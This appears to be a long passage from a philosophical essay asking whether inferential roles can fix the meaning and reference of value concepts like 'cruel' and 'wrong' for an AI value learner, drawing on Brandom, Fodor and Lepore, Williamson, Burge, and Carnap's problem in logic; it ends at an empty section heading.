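An inferentialist who wants to get from role to reference therefore needs a further rule, which Sinclair, following Christopher Peacocke, calls a *determination theory*. One such rule, that "unfair" applies to whatever is unfair, is true but useless to a learner. Peacocke's own rule is to choose the referent that makes the inferences in the role correct. Suppose people apply a concept $F$ to things when they are green, and infer "$x$ is coloured" from "$x$ is $F$". If $F$ stands for green, what they say is true and the inference never takes them from a truth to a falsehood. But the inference would also preserve truth if $F$ stood for blue. Only the link to green things excludes blue, and a hyper-inferentialist can't appeal to that link. Sinclair doubts that inferences alone could fix a real property for moral concepts to stand for, whereas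 Ralph Wedgwood thinks that a link to intention can.

A Bayesian learner trying to work out what "unfair" stands for doesn't need to assume either claim. It only needs to assume that people's inferences depend, with some errors, on what their concept stands for, which a philosopher who puts reference first can accept. If role determines reference, complete data about the role would be enough for the learner. Otherwise, it may also need to know how people came to use the word and what they were responding to.

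### A set of good implications

A learner can use an inferential role only if it can be written down. Ordinary logic isn't suitable because adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. Brandom's definition of entailment by incompatibility had a similar restriction, which he called Persistence, so it couldn't represent defeaters either. Ulf Hlobil and Brandom dropped the restriction in *Reasons for Logic, Logic for Reasons*. Brown (2026) sets out the book's definitions compactly in *A Category-theoretic Reconstruction of Logical Expressivism*.

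The starting point is a set $X$ of simple sentences. A candidate implication is a pair $(\Gamma, \Delta)$, where $\Gamma$ is a set of premises and $\Delta$ a set of conclusions. Some of these pairs are good, and

$$\Gamma \vdash \Delta$$

means that $(\Gamma, \Delta)$ is one of them. One can read this as the claim that accepting everything in $\Gamma$ while rejecting everything in $\Delta$ is out of bounds. To build a logic on top, Hlobil and Brandom need only one condition, *Containment*, which makes a pair good whenever some sentence appears on both sides.

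Here is a small fragment for "cruel". Let $X$ contain five sentences about Sam and a dog:

- $k$: Sam knowingly caused the dog pain.
- $s$: Sam was setting the dog's broken leg.
- $l$: Sam broke the law.
- $c$: What Sam did was cruel.
- $g$: Sam ought to feel guilty.

Suppose that people respond to four arguments as follows:

| Argument | Response | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| He knowingly caused the dog pain, so it was cruel. | accept | $\{k\} \vdash \{c\}$ |
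| It was cruel, so he ought to feel guilty. | accept | $\{c\} \vdash \{g\}$ |
| He broke the law, so it was cruel. | reject | $\{l\} \not\vdash \{c\}$ |
| He knowingly caused the dog pain, but he was setting its broken leg, so it was cruel. | reject, so $s$ is a defeater | $\{k, s\} \not\vdash \{c\}$ |

The role of $c$ has two halves, one for its use as a premise and one for its use as a conclusion:

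$$\text{Prem}(c) = \{(\Theta, \Omega) : \{c\} \cup \Theta \vdash \Omega\}, \qquad \text{Conc}(c) = \{(\Theta, \Omega) : \Theta \vdash \{c\} \cup \Omega\}.$$

$\text{Prem}(c)$ collects everything that, together with $c$, makes a good implication with $c$ among the premises, and $\text{Conc}(c)$ does the same with $c$ among the conclusions. In this fragment, $\text{Prem}(c)$ contains $(\varnothing, \{g\})$. $\text{Conc}(c)$ contains $(\{k\}, \varnothing)$ but not $(\{l\}, \varnothing)$ or $(\{k, s\}, \varnothing)$. The pair of halves is the conceptual content of $c$. (Brown's official definition applies the same operation a second time, which loses no information.)

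Five sentences give $2^5 \times 2^5 = 1{,}024$ candidate implications. Containment settles the 781 trivial ones and people's four responses settle four more, which leaves 239 open. Unlike in the payment example, accepting an argument here settles only one implication, since any further premise might defeat it. The formalism can record every exception but has no rule for generalising, so the learner has to assume for itself that most premises, such as the colour of Sam's coat, make no difference.

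Two good implications also do not always combine into a third. Many people would accept "A three-year-old pulled the cat's tail to hear it howl, so that was cruel" and "That was cruel, so whoever did it deserves punishment", but few would accept that the three-year-old deserves punishment. A learner that automatically joined the two steps would wrongly conclude that the child does.

Allen's Elenchus is a way of collecting such a set by conversation. A person states what they accept and deny, and a language model looks for combinations that seem incoherent. For example, it might flag accepting $k$ while denying $c$. The implication $\{k\} \vdash \{c\}$ is added to the set if the person then withdraws one of the two positions, but not if they dispute the incoherence. Allen tried this in one session on PROV-O, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from. The resulting implications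 corresponded to design decisions independently documented in the standard's history.

One session on a technical standard is weak evidence about moral concepts. The system also leaves both implications the person contested and implications nobody raised out of the set, so a value learner would have to store rejections separately to tell them apart. Allen considers objections the model fails to raise a more serious problem than spurious ones, because the person can dismiss a spurious objection and lose only a turn.

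### Definitions, associations and verdicts

Sinclair treats a definition, which gives conditions that are necessary and together sufficient, as a special case of an inferential role. If "knowledge" meant "justified true belief", its role would consist of inferences from knowledge to justification, truth and belief, and from those three together back to knowledge. But a role can also depend on resemblance to typical examples, or lead to disapproval, and no definition captures a role like that.

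An inferential role also differs from a statistical association between words. "Cruel" often appears next to "unusual" because the US Constitution forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", but nobody infers that a cruel act must be unusual. "Cruel" and "kind" appear in similar sentences although they exclude each other. In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum describe inference, at its core, as a step from one thought to another that follows a rule built into the mind. Thinking of salt may make someone think of pepper, but salt on the table is no reason to believe that there is pepper.

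A role also differs from a set of verdicts. Concepts with different roles can get the same verdicts, as "unfair" and "against the rulebook" did at the painters' firm. Two people can also give "cruel" the same role and reach different verdicts. Both may accept "It causes pain for no good reason, so it is cruel" but disagree about whether angling is cruel, because only one of them thinks that fish feel pain. Someone who saw only their verdicts might wrongly conclude that they mean different things by "cruel".

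### Do language models have inferential roles?

A language model trained only on text has never seen a dog, so it is a natural test case for hyper-inferentialism. Arai and Tsugawa argue that inferentialism suits such models better than the usual account, which equates a word's meaning with the distribution of contexts it appears in. Models learn to infer "fruit" from "apple" without anyone programming in the rules of logic, and Sellars thought material inference worked the same way. Arai and Tsugawa suggest that text-only models fit hyper-inferentialism, while models that also take in images could fit the strong version. They compare the human ratings used in training to the sanctions by which a community enforces its norms. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, had already argued that such models really understand and don't just simulate understanding.

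Arai and Tsugawa concede that their account has problems. Inferentialism works with separate propositions, whereas the models process continuous vectors, and it isn't clear that a model is the sort of rational agent Brandom had in mind. They also imagine replacing every "Apples are red" in the training data with "Apples are rainbow-colored". They expect that the model would come to treat this as true, because people are its only connection to the world. Its training texts and raters would likewise determine the inferential role it gives "cruel".

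The main objection is that taking part in giving reasons requires being held to commitments. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that people assess and rely on what a model produces, but the model undertakes no commitments. To undertake one, it would have to be in a position where others could challenge it, sanction it and withdraw its entitlements, and where it had to bear the consequences. Fenoglio holds that no behaviour could prove that a model is in such a position, and that greater capability wouldn't change this. He leaves open whether future institutions could put an AI system in such a position. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) raises the practical problem that readers use a model's overconfident claims as premises for further reasoning, and the model never has to answer for the result.

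Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, rejects the comparison between training and sanctions. Sambrotta argues that when we correct a child's use of a word, we treat her as answerable for what she said, whereas training only adjusts a model to statistical patterns. Sambrotta adds that these patterns concern which words occur together and differ in kind from norms of inference. This second argument is less convincing than the first, because which words people write next depends partly on what they accept as a reason for what. A system that predicts text well therefore has to learn some of their inferences.

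Researchers can test whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) proposes a measure of whether models stay consistent with what their assertions commit them to. For example, anyone who claims that Paris is the capital of France can't coherently deny that France is a sovereign country. In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) examined one answer by Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends, then stipulated a finding that contradicted one of the answer's premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its view, but it didn't clearly withdraw the premise, though a single answer is limited evidence.

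More tests of this kind won't end the dispute, because the two sides mostly disagree about what meaning is. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace the wider debate about language models to old disagreements over the nature of language and cognition. A language model can have an inferential role if that role consists of dispositions to infer, but on Fenoglio's account, current models have no such role if it consists of commitments for which others hold the speaker responsible.

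A value learner may not need to reason with a value concept itself to learn how other people reason with it. An anthropologist can find out which inferences a community draws from "That is taboo" without following the taboo herself. Similarly, a system that sorts complaints about work shifts could accurately record how staff reason about unfairness, while the company remains responsible for the system's decisions.

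## Which inferences belong to the concept

People accept many inferences that involve the word "wrong", and a value learner has to work out which of them belong to the concept and which only reflect people's opinions. An anthropologist who studies a taboo has the same problem. When someone says "That is taboo, so my uncle will be furious", the anthropologist learns more about the uncle than about the concept.

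Suppose a doctor gives a dying man a lethal injection because he has asked for one. Marta thinks that this was not wrong, and Owen thinks that it was. They respond to five arguments about the doctor:

| Argument | Marta | Owen |
|---|---|---|
| He was dying in pain and asked for it, so it was not wrong. | accepts | rejects |
| She killed him, so it was wrong. | rejects | accepts |
| It was wrong, so she should not have done it. | accepts | accepts |
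| It was wrong of her, so it would be wrong of anyone in exactly her position. | accepts | accepts |
| The law allows it, so it is not wrong. | rejects | rejects |

(Marta can accept a step from "It was wrong" without believing that it was.) The two of them seem to disagree about euthanasia while meaning the same thing by "wrong". But if inferential role determines meaning, a short argument suggests that they don't:

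1. The inferences people draw with "wrong" determine what they mean by it.
2. No two people draw exactly the same inferences with it.
3. So no two people mean the same thing by it.

*Semantic holism* is the view that all of a word's inferences contribute to its meaning. If this is right, Marta and Owen are talking past each other, and a learner has no shared concept to find. Fodor and Lepore point out in *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* that nobody could translate anything or contradict anyone either. Nobody could even change their mind, because a person who seemed to change their mind about euthanasia would have started to mean something else by "wrong".

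### A core of inferences

One possible answer is that only a core of inferences makes up a concept's meaning. "It was wrong, so she should not have done it" looks like part of what "wrong" means, whereas "She killed him, so it was wrong" looks like Owen's opinion. On this view, Marta and Owen share the concept if they both accept the core, even if they disagree about other inferences.

It is hard to say what puts an inference in the core. Philosophers traditionally called a sentence *analytic* if its meaning alone makes it true ("All bachelors are unmarried") and *synthetic* if its truth also depends on the world ("All bachelors are untidy"). In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), W. V. Quine argued that nobody had explained this distinction without relying on notions like sameness of meaning, which need just as much explaining. He also argued that we test our beliefs in groups, so we can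 give up any one of them if we change enough of the others. For example, English law accepted "He was her husband, so it was not rape" until 1991, and a lawyer in 1900 might well have said that this followed from the meaning of "rape". Most people would now say that the lawyer was wrong about rape, not just using the word in an older sense. A learner that had put this inference in the core would have concluded that the judges who rejected it in 1991 were using "rape" in a new sense.

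Fodor and Lepore add an argument from *compositionality*, the principle that the meaning of a phrase depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. This is how people understand sentences they have never heard before. But inferences don't combine this way. Suppose someone believes that there are 1,000 cows and 1,000 brown things, that ten of them are brown cows, and that nine of those ten are dangerous and nothing else is. This person thinks that a cow or a brown thing has a 0.9% chance of being dangerous, but that a brown cow has a 90% chance. No amount of information about "brown" and "cow" separately would reveal that they infer "dangerous" from "brown cow". So the meaning can't be the full set of inferences.

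Analytic inferences, which are valid because of what their words mean, do combine properly, so a defender of inferential role could restrict the core to those. But this would explain meaning in terms of meaning, and if Quine is right, there are no such inferences anyway. Fodor and Lepore conclude that one can't hold all three of these claims: that meaning is inferential role, that meaning is compositional, and that there is no principled line between analytic and synthetic. They regard compositionality as non-negotiable. Compositionality alone guarantees a few inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "brown", but it doesn't distinguish "brown cow, so animal" from "brown cow, so dangerous". Likewise, a learner can use it to conclude that a cruel joke is a joke, but not to decide whether "cruel, so wrong" is part of the concept of cruelty.

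In *Does an Inferential Role Semantics Rest Upon a Mistake?*, Boghossian (1993) replies that the core needn't be analytic. Perhaps nobody counts as meaning what we mean by "rattling" and "dangerous" unless they are prepared to infer the second from the first. It wouldn't follow that everything that rattles is dangerous. People would have to *treat* the inference as good, but it could still be bad. *Holophobia* similarly argues that to avoid extreme holism we only need to distinguish what a thinker treats as if it were analytic.

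This reply helps a learner, because the learner can observe what people treat as beyond question. It also means that finding the core wouldn't show that its inferences are correct. But Boghossian admitted in 1993 that nobody had come close to a plausible specification of the core, and widespread agreement on an inference isn't enough to place it there. Nearly everyone will infer "It will hurt" from "He is going to put his hand in the fire", but few would want to make that inference part of the meaning of "fire".

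The philosopher Christopher Peacocke proposed a test that doesn't mention meaning. An inference belongs to the core if people find it *primitively compelling*, that is, compelling without support from any other beliefs. For example, people find it primitively compelling to infer "Mary ate the apple" from "Mary ate the apple and the pear." The test works less well for morality. Owen might find "She killed him, so it was wrong" compelling without any theory about the sanctity of life, yet Marta, who rejects the inference, seems to understand "wrong" perfectly well.

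### Must everyone accept the core?

In *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007), Timothy Williamson argued that understanding a sentence or inference never requires accepting it. His main example is "Every vixen is a female fox". Someone could reject this sentence because they believe that a few immature male foxes are vixens too, and still be a competent speaker of English. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011), a set of university teaching notes on Williamson's argument, points out that we could truthfully report that this person thinks some vixens are male.

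Fluent speakers with unusual views can fail to accept even "Every vixen is a vixen". Williamson imagines two such speakers, Peter and Stephen. Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" implies that there is at least one F, and he believes a conspiracy theory on which there are no foxes, so he doubts the sentence. Stephen rejects it because he thinks that "vixen" is vague and that sentences about borderline cases are neither true nor false. We can suppose that both have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist that they are using the word in its ordinary sense, which makes it hard to say that they don't understand it.

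The logician Vann McGee is a real example. *Modus ponens* is the rule that allows one to infer B from "If A, then B" and A, and philosophers often say that anyone who understands "if" must accept it. In 1985 McGee published an apparent counterexample. Before the American election of 1980, polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan well ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with another Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe two things:

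- If the winner is a Republican, then if Reagan loses, Anderson will win.
- The winner will be a Republican.

"A Counterexample to Modus Ponens" (McGee 1985) gives an example in which people seem to have good reason to believe the premises of a modus ponens inference but not its conclusion. Polls before the 1980 US presidential election showed Reagan, a Republican, well ahead of Carter, a Democrat, with Anderson, the other Republican, a distant third. People who had seen the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan lost, Anderson would win. By modus ponens, it follows that if Reagan lost, Anderson would win. But they had no reason to believe that, since Carter was in second place. Most philosophers still think that modus ponens is valid. Even if McGee is mistaken, though, he understands the word "if", so it seems that a person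 can have the concept without accepting every instance of modus ponens.

J. L. Mackie argued in 1977 that ordinary moral claims are all false, because they presuppose objective values and there aren't any. On his theory, the inference "He tortured the child for fun, so what he did was wrong" has a false conclusion even when its premise is true. Yet Mackie plainly had moral concepts, since he wrote a book about them. A learner that counted people as understanding "wrong" only if they accepted this inference would have discarded his answers.

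Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, defends the idea that a core of inferences belongs to a concept. He imagines Vanna, an expert who comes to reject the step from "A and B" to "A" because it causes trouble in quantum mechanics. She isn't a counterexample if she still feels the step's pull when she considers it by itself, as someone who knows that two lines are equal may still see one as longer. But if she stops feeling any pull, and can't see why anyone would infer "Mary ate the apple" from a conjunction that contains it, Boghossian doubts that she still means "and". Williamson (2020), in *Boghossian on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori Once Again*, replies that people can lose such a pull by learning, as when a beginner in mathematics gradually stops being tempted by a mistake.

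Wright (2023), in *On the Status and Sources of the A Priori*, thinks that both sides start from a mistake. To grasp a concept is to know what counts as using it properly, and a person can know this without using the concept. His example is the old slur "Boche". People who used it inferred from someone's being German that he was a Boche, and from this that he was cruel. A historian can know both inferences and refuse on moral grounds to make either. Wright adds that following a concept's rules is still the default, and that people who don't follow them owe an explanation. This suggests that researchers could ask respondents not only whether they accept an argument, but also whether someone who rejected it would be misusing the word or only making a mistake about the subject. Marta could then say that Owen is wrong about euthanasia but isn't misusing the word. Quine would doubt that people's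 answers track a real distinction, but researchers could still use them as data.

Wikforss, in *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?*, accepts Williamson's examples but not his conclusion. She notices that each of his eccentric characters has other beliefs that explain the odd claim. We can make sense of someone who insists that a neighbour's three-year-old is an adult if he also believes that the local water slows people's growth. If he has no such theory and can't explain his claim, we would conclude that he doesn't know what "adult" means. So a person can reject any single inference and keep the concept, provided that enough of their other beliefs fit together to explain the rejection. Owen easily meets this condition, because a belief that nobody may kill the innocent explains all his differences from Marta. On this view, a learner can't test understanding with one question and has to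 interpret a person's answers as a whole.

### Similar meanings and public rules

Another response to the argument about "wrong" is to concede that no two people mean exactly the same thing and settle for similar meanings. Fodor and Lepore object that nobody has any idea how to make similarity of meaning precise. If meanings only roughly matched, they argue, people who knew all the words in a new sentence would only "sort of" understand it, and it isn't clear what that would mean. Pessin (1995) answers in *In Defense of Conceptual Holism* that holism has these problems in principle but can avoid them in practice.

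A machine could calculate how far people's answers overlap, but the people who agree most often don't always share a concept. Suppose Marta and Owen share a concept of wrongness, while Leah uses "wrong" to mean "against the law". On a hundred arguments about theft, fraud and assault, Leah might agree with Marta 95 times, and Owen might agree with Marta only 88 times. Leah's different meaning shows when she accepts "The law allows it, so it is not wrong". To give this argument more weight than the others, the learner would have to know that it matters more to the concept, which is the problem of the core again.

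Wikforss has a better suggestion: different patterns of inference can determine the same meaning, just as 7 + 5 and 9 + 3 have the same total. The short argument overlooks the possibility that two people may still mean the same thing even if people's inferences determine what they mean and no two people draw the same ones. We then need a rule that assigns meanings to patterns. Wikforss thinks it will probably involve the *principle of charity*, which is to interpret people in a way that makes their beliefs reasonable. A learner would then look for one hypothesis about "wrong" that makes sense of both Marta's answers and Owen's, given what else each of them believes. But "reasonable" is also a value term, so the learner needs some standard of reasonableness before it begins.

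Brandom would say that we should compare people's commitments rather than their habits. On this view, Marta and Owen are bound by the same public rules for "wrong" but disagree about what those rules commit them to. Quine's problem comes up again, though, because communities enforce their opinions as firmly as their definitions. Owen's church may be quicker to correct a member who defends euthanasia than one who uses "wrong" oddly. It is also unclear who belongs to the community. Wikforss raises this problem against Williamson, who appeals to a whole community's use of a word. Wikforss argues that people share a language only if they mean the same things by their words, not just if they use the same sounds.

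Fodor and Lepore object more generally to theories that start from whole sentences, as Brandom's does. They hold that what a sentence means depends on what its words mean, and that a mind could think *of* things without being able to think *that* anything is so. But they allow that someone interpreting a foreign language probably has to start from sentences. A value learner is in much the same position, so it can start from the arguments people accept even if Fodor and Lepore are right about meaning.

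### Surroundings and experts

Identifying the right core inferences might not be enough to determine what a concept refers to. On Putnam's Twin Earth, people draw the same inferences with "water" as we do but refer to a different liquid. Sinclair describes how inferences and surroundings could together determine reference. The inferences provide a description, roughly "whatever mostly causes us to call things water", and the word refers to the liquid on the planet that fits it. A learner would then have to study people's surroundings as well as their inferences.

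Tyler Burge argued in 1979 that reference can depend on other people too. In his best-known example, a man who has had arthritis for years tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis occurs only in joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge holds that the man had a false belief about arthritis all along. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and habits of reasoning, in a community where "arthritis" also covers ailments outside the joints. There the man means something else by the word, and his claim is true. He draws the same inferences in both cases, so the difference in meaning must come from how the people around him use the word.

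Charity limits this. According to Wikforss, Burge thought that someone who claims to drink orangutans for breakfast is probably talking about orange juice, even though zoologists use the word for an ape.

The patient defers to the doctor because he was trying to use the word as doctors do. It is much less clear whom people would defer to in this way about "wrong". If a professor of ethics told Owen that euthanasia is permissible, he would want to hear her arguments, and he might still disagree. In Sommers's surveys, most lay people thought that a deceived person could still consent, and they probably wouldn't all have changed their minds if told that courts disagree. People do defer to experts on the facts that moral judgments depend on. Somebody who thinks that angling isn't cruel may ask a biologist whether fish feel pain, but probably won't ask one whether it is cruel to cause pain for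 sport.

A learner could use differences in how people respond to specialists as evidence. People who withdraw an inference as soon as they hear that a specialist rejects it are probably leaving that part of the concept's reference to specialists, while people who ask for reasons first probably aren't.

If experts settled what value concepts refer to, the experts as a group could never be wrong, and letting the community's agreement settle it has the same drawback. Burge himself later argued that experts can be mistaken, so their practice can't fix the meaning. Surroundings may also matter less for moral words than for words like "water", since Sinclair argues that intuitions about Twin Earth are reversed when the word is "right".

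### Thick concepts and new situations

"Wrong" can apply to almost any kind of act. Philosophers, following Bernard Williams, call a concept *thick* if it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel", "brave" and "chaste" do. Calling an act cruel implies that somebody suffers or was meant to, and usually condemns the act as well. Thick concepts therefore seem to give a learner more inferences that could belong to the core than "wrong" does.

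The descriptive inferences are harder to reject than the evaluative ones. If someone called a filing cabinet cruel, we would look for a joke or a metaphor. But plenty of people know exactly what "chaste" means and see nothing admirable in chastity. A fan of bullfighting might say "It is cruel, and there is nothing wrong with it", or "It is art, so it is not cruel". In the first case he gives up the step from "cruel" to "wrong", and in the second he adds an exception to the step from suffering to "cruel". He goes to the same bullfights either way, so we can tell which he has done only by seeing how he responds to each step.

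Some philosophers hope to split a thick concept such as cruelty into a neutral description and an attitude. A learner could then pick out everything that is cruel from the description alone. John McDowell argued that such a split may be impossible, because outsiders who didn't understand what a community cares about might be unable to predict which new cases it would apply the word to. "Causes suffering" is too broad a description of cruelty, since it covers vaccinating a baby. "Causes suffering for no good reason" is closer, but one can't recognize good reasons without some idea of what matters.

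New situations make it even harder to tell which inferences belong to a concept. Suppose a company breeds hens that can't feel pain and keeps them in cages too small to turn round in. Some people will say this can't be cruel because nothing suffers, while others will say it is cruel to make an animal like that in the first place. The old inferences about cruelty support the first group, but only because people formed them before anyone had to consider such hens.

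Robert Miles, who writes and makes videos about AI safety, has argued that the problem extends to concepts that don't look evaluative. He was discussing *eliciting latent knowledge*, a research programme that aims to get AI systems to report truthfully what they know. The programme is attractive partly because it seems to avoid having to teach machines values. Developers would train a system on factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal, and people would use its answers to judge plans by their own values. Miles objects that a plan may lead to situations so strange that people's existing concepts no longer clearly apply. People would then revise their concepts in ways that depend on what they care about. Developers deliberately leave those values out of the training questions, so even a system that learned people's present concepts perfectly couldn't predict how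 people would extend them.

The history of "dead" supports him. Ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, so the old signs of death no longer always occurred together. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed to count such patients as dead. Its reasons included the burden on families and hospitals and the controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. A machine that had learned only how doctors used the word in 1930 would have had little chance of predicting this proposal.

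Extending a concept to a new case doesn't always depend on values, however. When chemists first made radioactive gold, they could call it gold because it had the same atomic number as the gold in people's rings, whatever anybody thought of it. So Miles's argument applies best where nothing in the world settles whether a concept covers a new case, as with "dead" and perhaps "cruel". To predict the committee's decision, the machine would have had to learn its members' values, including how much they cared about families and transplants. This is true even if, as one could object, how people revise their concepts is itself a fact that a good enough predictor could learn from factual questions about people.

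## A test case from logic: do rules of inference fix meaning?

A learner that fails to work out what "cruel" stands for may have seen too few inferences, or perhaps no number would have been enough. The words "and", "or" and "not" provide a cleaner test. A short list of rules generates every valid argument that depends on these words alone, so we can imagine a learner that has all of these arguments, with no mistakes, no defeaters and no dispute about the core. We also know what it should find, because in classical logic each word stands for a truth table: "not p" is true exactly when p is false, and "p or q" is false only when p and q are both false.

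Rudolf Carnap proved in *Formalization of Logic* (1943) that even this learner could not recover the truth tables for "or" and "not".

### Carnap's two deviant valuations

A *valuation* labels every sentence, simple or compound, as true or false. We can't assume it follows the truth tables, since the learner is trying to find them. A valuation *fits* an argument unless it makes all the premises true and the conclusion false.

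Every valuation that fits the valid arguments gives "and" its usual truth table. The argument "p, q, so p and q" is valid, so "p and q" is true when p and q are both true. The arguments "p and q, so p" and "p and q, so q" are also valid, so "p and q" is false in the other three rows, where at least one of p and q is false.

The valuation that makes every sentence true never makes a conclusion false, so it fits every argument. But it makes both "p" and "not p" true, which the truth table for "not" rules out.

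Carnap's other kind of deviant valuation is subtler. One example makes a sentence true if it is a *theorem*, meaning that one can prove it from no premises, and false otherwise. "It is raining or it is not raining" is a theorem, but neither half is. To see that this valuation fits every valid argument, suppose first that all the premises are theorems. Then one can prove the premises and follow the argument to its conclusion, so the conclusion is a theorem as well, and therefore true. If some premise isn't a theorem, that premise is false, and the argument doesn't lead from truths to a falsehood. Yet the valuation breaks the tables for both "or" and "not":

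| Sentence | Ordinary valuation | Everything true | Only theorems true |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | true | false |
| not p | false | true | false |
| p or not p | true | true | true |
| p and not p | false | true | false |

Valid arguments lead from proved claims to proved claims, just as they lead from truths to truths, so the arguments people accept don't show whether they are tracking truth or proof. For example, a detective who counts only what the evidence proves will grant that the butler did it or didn't, without accepting either alternative as proved. The theorems-only valuation describes such a detective with no evidence. Paseau (2019), in *Inferentialism and Meaning Underdetermination*, imagines someone who accepts only theorems but reasons from suppositions as everyone does. She is extremely cautious, but he finds nothing wrong with her logic.

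Telling the learner which arguments people reject doesn't help it rule out the deviant valuations. To explain why "p or q, so p" is invalid, the learner needs only one valuation on which the premise is true and the conclusion false, and the ordinary valuations already include one. Adding the deviant valuations leaves exactly the same arguments valid.

Adding the platitudes that "p" is true if and only if p, and false if and only if not p, doesn't help either. Raatikainen (2008) points out in *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants* that they don't prevent a sentence from being both true and false. One could add that a sentence is not both, but this uses "not", the word whose meaning is in doubt.

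### Adding rejection

Timothy Smiley (1996) and Ian Rumfitt (2000) proposed to include rejections in arguments alongside assertions. In Rumfitt's notation, $+A$ stands for "Is it the case that A? Yes" and $-A$ for "Is it the case that A? No". A "yes" is correct if A is true, a "no" is correct if A is not true, and a good argument never leads from correct answers to an incorrect one. Two of the rules are

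$$+A \;\Rightarrow\; -(\text{not } A), \qquad\qquad -A,\; -B \;\Rightarrow\; -(A \text{ or } B).$$

If every sentence is true, the rule on the left leads from a correct "yes" to an incorrect "no". If only theorems are true, "no" is the correct answer to both "p" and "not p". The rule on the right then gives "no" for "p or not p", which is incorrect because "p or not p" is a theorem. Only valuations that follow the truth tables satisfy the full set of rules.

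Another repair lets an argument have several conclusions, at least one of which must be true if all the premises are. From "p or q" one may then infer the pair "p, q". The theorems-only valuation doesn't fit this rule, because it makes "p or not p" true but both "p" and "not p" false. One may also infer an empty list of conclusions from "p" and "not p". This means that they can't both be true, which excludes the valuation that makes everything true. Hlobil and Brandom's implications have this form, and their reading of a good implication also relies on rejection.

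Carnap himself suggested using several conclusions. The logician Alonzo Church objected in a review that this was "a concealed use of semantics", as Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016) recount in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*. They agree that one seems to need "or" to understand a list of alternative conclusions, and perhaps "not" to understand rejection. This is a serious objection for a philosopher who wants rules alone to create meaning. A learner can be less strict, since it can observe people saying no. But it must assume that an assertion and a rejection of the same claim are never both correct. Otherwise it could treat every answer as correct, and Carnap's problem would return.

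### Restricting the interpretations

Bonnay and Westerståhl keep ordinary arguments and limit which interpretations the learner considers. They require that at least one sentence be false, which excludes the valuation that makes everything true. They also require compositionality, applied to truth values instead of meanings. The theorems-only valuation violates this. It makes "p" and "p and not p" both false, but it makes "not p" false and "not (p and not p)" true, so "not" gives different results for the same truth value. Bonnay and Westerståhl show that the two requirements together leave only the truth tables. They prove a similar result for a richer setting where each sentence stands for a set of possible worlds.

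They defend compositionality as something a learner may expect of any language, because it best explains how anyone could learn one. Murzi and Topey, in *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?* (2024), object that use was supposed to determine meaning on its own, without the help of prior facts about meaning. This is a good objection to inferentialists who make that claim, but it doesn't affect a learner, which needs a prior anyway.

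Vann McGee hoped to do without compositionality. He took the rules of logic to be *open-ended*, so that they stay valid however people extend their language. He assumed that not everything is true, then argued against valuations that make some sentence $\varphi$ and its negation both false:

1. Add a new sentence $\theta$ to the language that is true in exactly those valuations.
2. $\theta$ and $\varphi$ are never true together, so $\theta$ implies "not $\varphi$".
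3. $\theta$ and "not $\varphi$" are never true together either, so $\theta$ implies "not not $\varphi$".
4. So $\theta$ implies a contradiction and is never true, which means that there are no such valuations.

Brîncuș (2019), in *Are the open-ended rules for negation categorical?*, replies that no language could contain $\theta$. The sentence $\theta$ would have to be true in the theorems-only valuation, so it would have to be a theorem. But theorems are also true in all the ordinary valuations, where $\theta$ is supposed to be false. The contradiction therefore refutes step 1 but does not rule out the deviant valuations.

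Murzi and Topey's *Categoricity by convention* (2021) defends a different repair, which James Garson had worked out but not endorsed. People accept some arguments if they accept others. For instance, someone who accepts the arguments from p to r and from q to r will also accept the argument from "p or q" to r. Murzi and Topey require that any valuation that fits the arguments such a rule starts from also fit the argument it ends with. The theorems-only valuation fails this test. It fits "p, so p", and it fits "not p, so p" because it makes the premise false, but it doesn't fit "p or not p, so p". To use this repair, a learner would need to ask people which arguments they would accept *if* they accepted certain others.

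### What "everything" covers

The usual rules of inference also don't fix the meaning of words like "everything" and "everyone". Bonnay and Westerståhl prove that the rules allow "everything" to mean "everything in a certain group", as long as the group includes whatever the language can name. Suppose a learner studies arguments about whether everyone deserves a fair hearing, in which the only people named are citizens. The learner could take "everyone" to mean every citizen, and every argument would still be valid.

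To exclude such readings, Bonnay and Westerståhl also require that the meaning of logical words not depend on which particular things we are talking about. If the group contains Ida but not Jon, swapping the two changes the group. Only a group that contains everyone stays the same under every swap.

Murzi and Topey want to derive this requirement from how people reason. Suppose that someone outside the group has no name, and we extend the language by naming him "Jon". "Everyone is someone other than Jon" is then true, because "everyone" covers only the group. But the rule that what holds of everyone holds of each person now yields "Jon is someone other than Jon", which is false. If people accept the rule however their language grows, nobody can be outside the group. This argument requires only that anything could have a name, a much weaker assumption than McGee's about $\theta$.

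The philosopher Hartry Field objected that a related argument of McGee's relies on a future ability to pin down what words refer to, when the puzzle was how anyone could do so at all. Murzi and Topey answer that the extended language only has to be possible. People apply the rule because of a sentence's form, so they are disposed to apply it even in languages they will never speak. Similarly, a bathroom mirror is disposed to shatter if someone hits it with a hammer on Mars, even if it can never get there.

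### The analogy with value concepts

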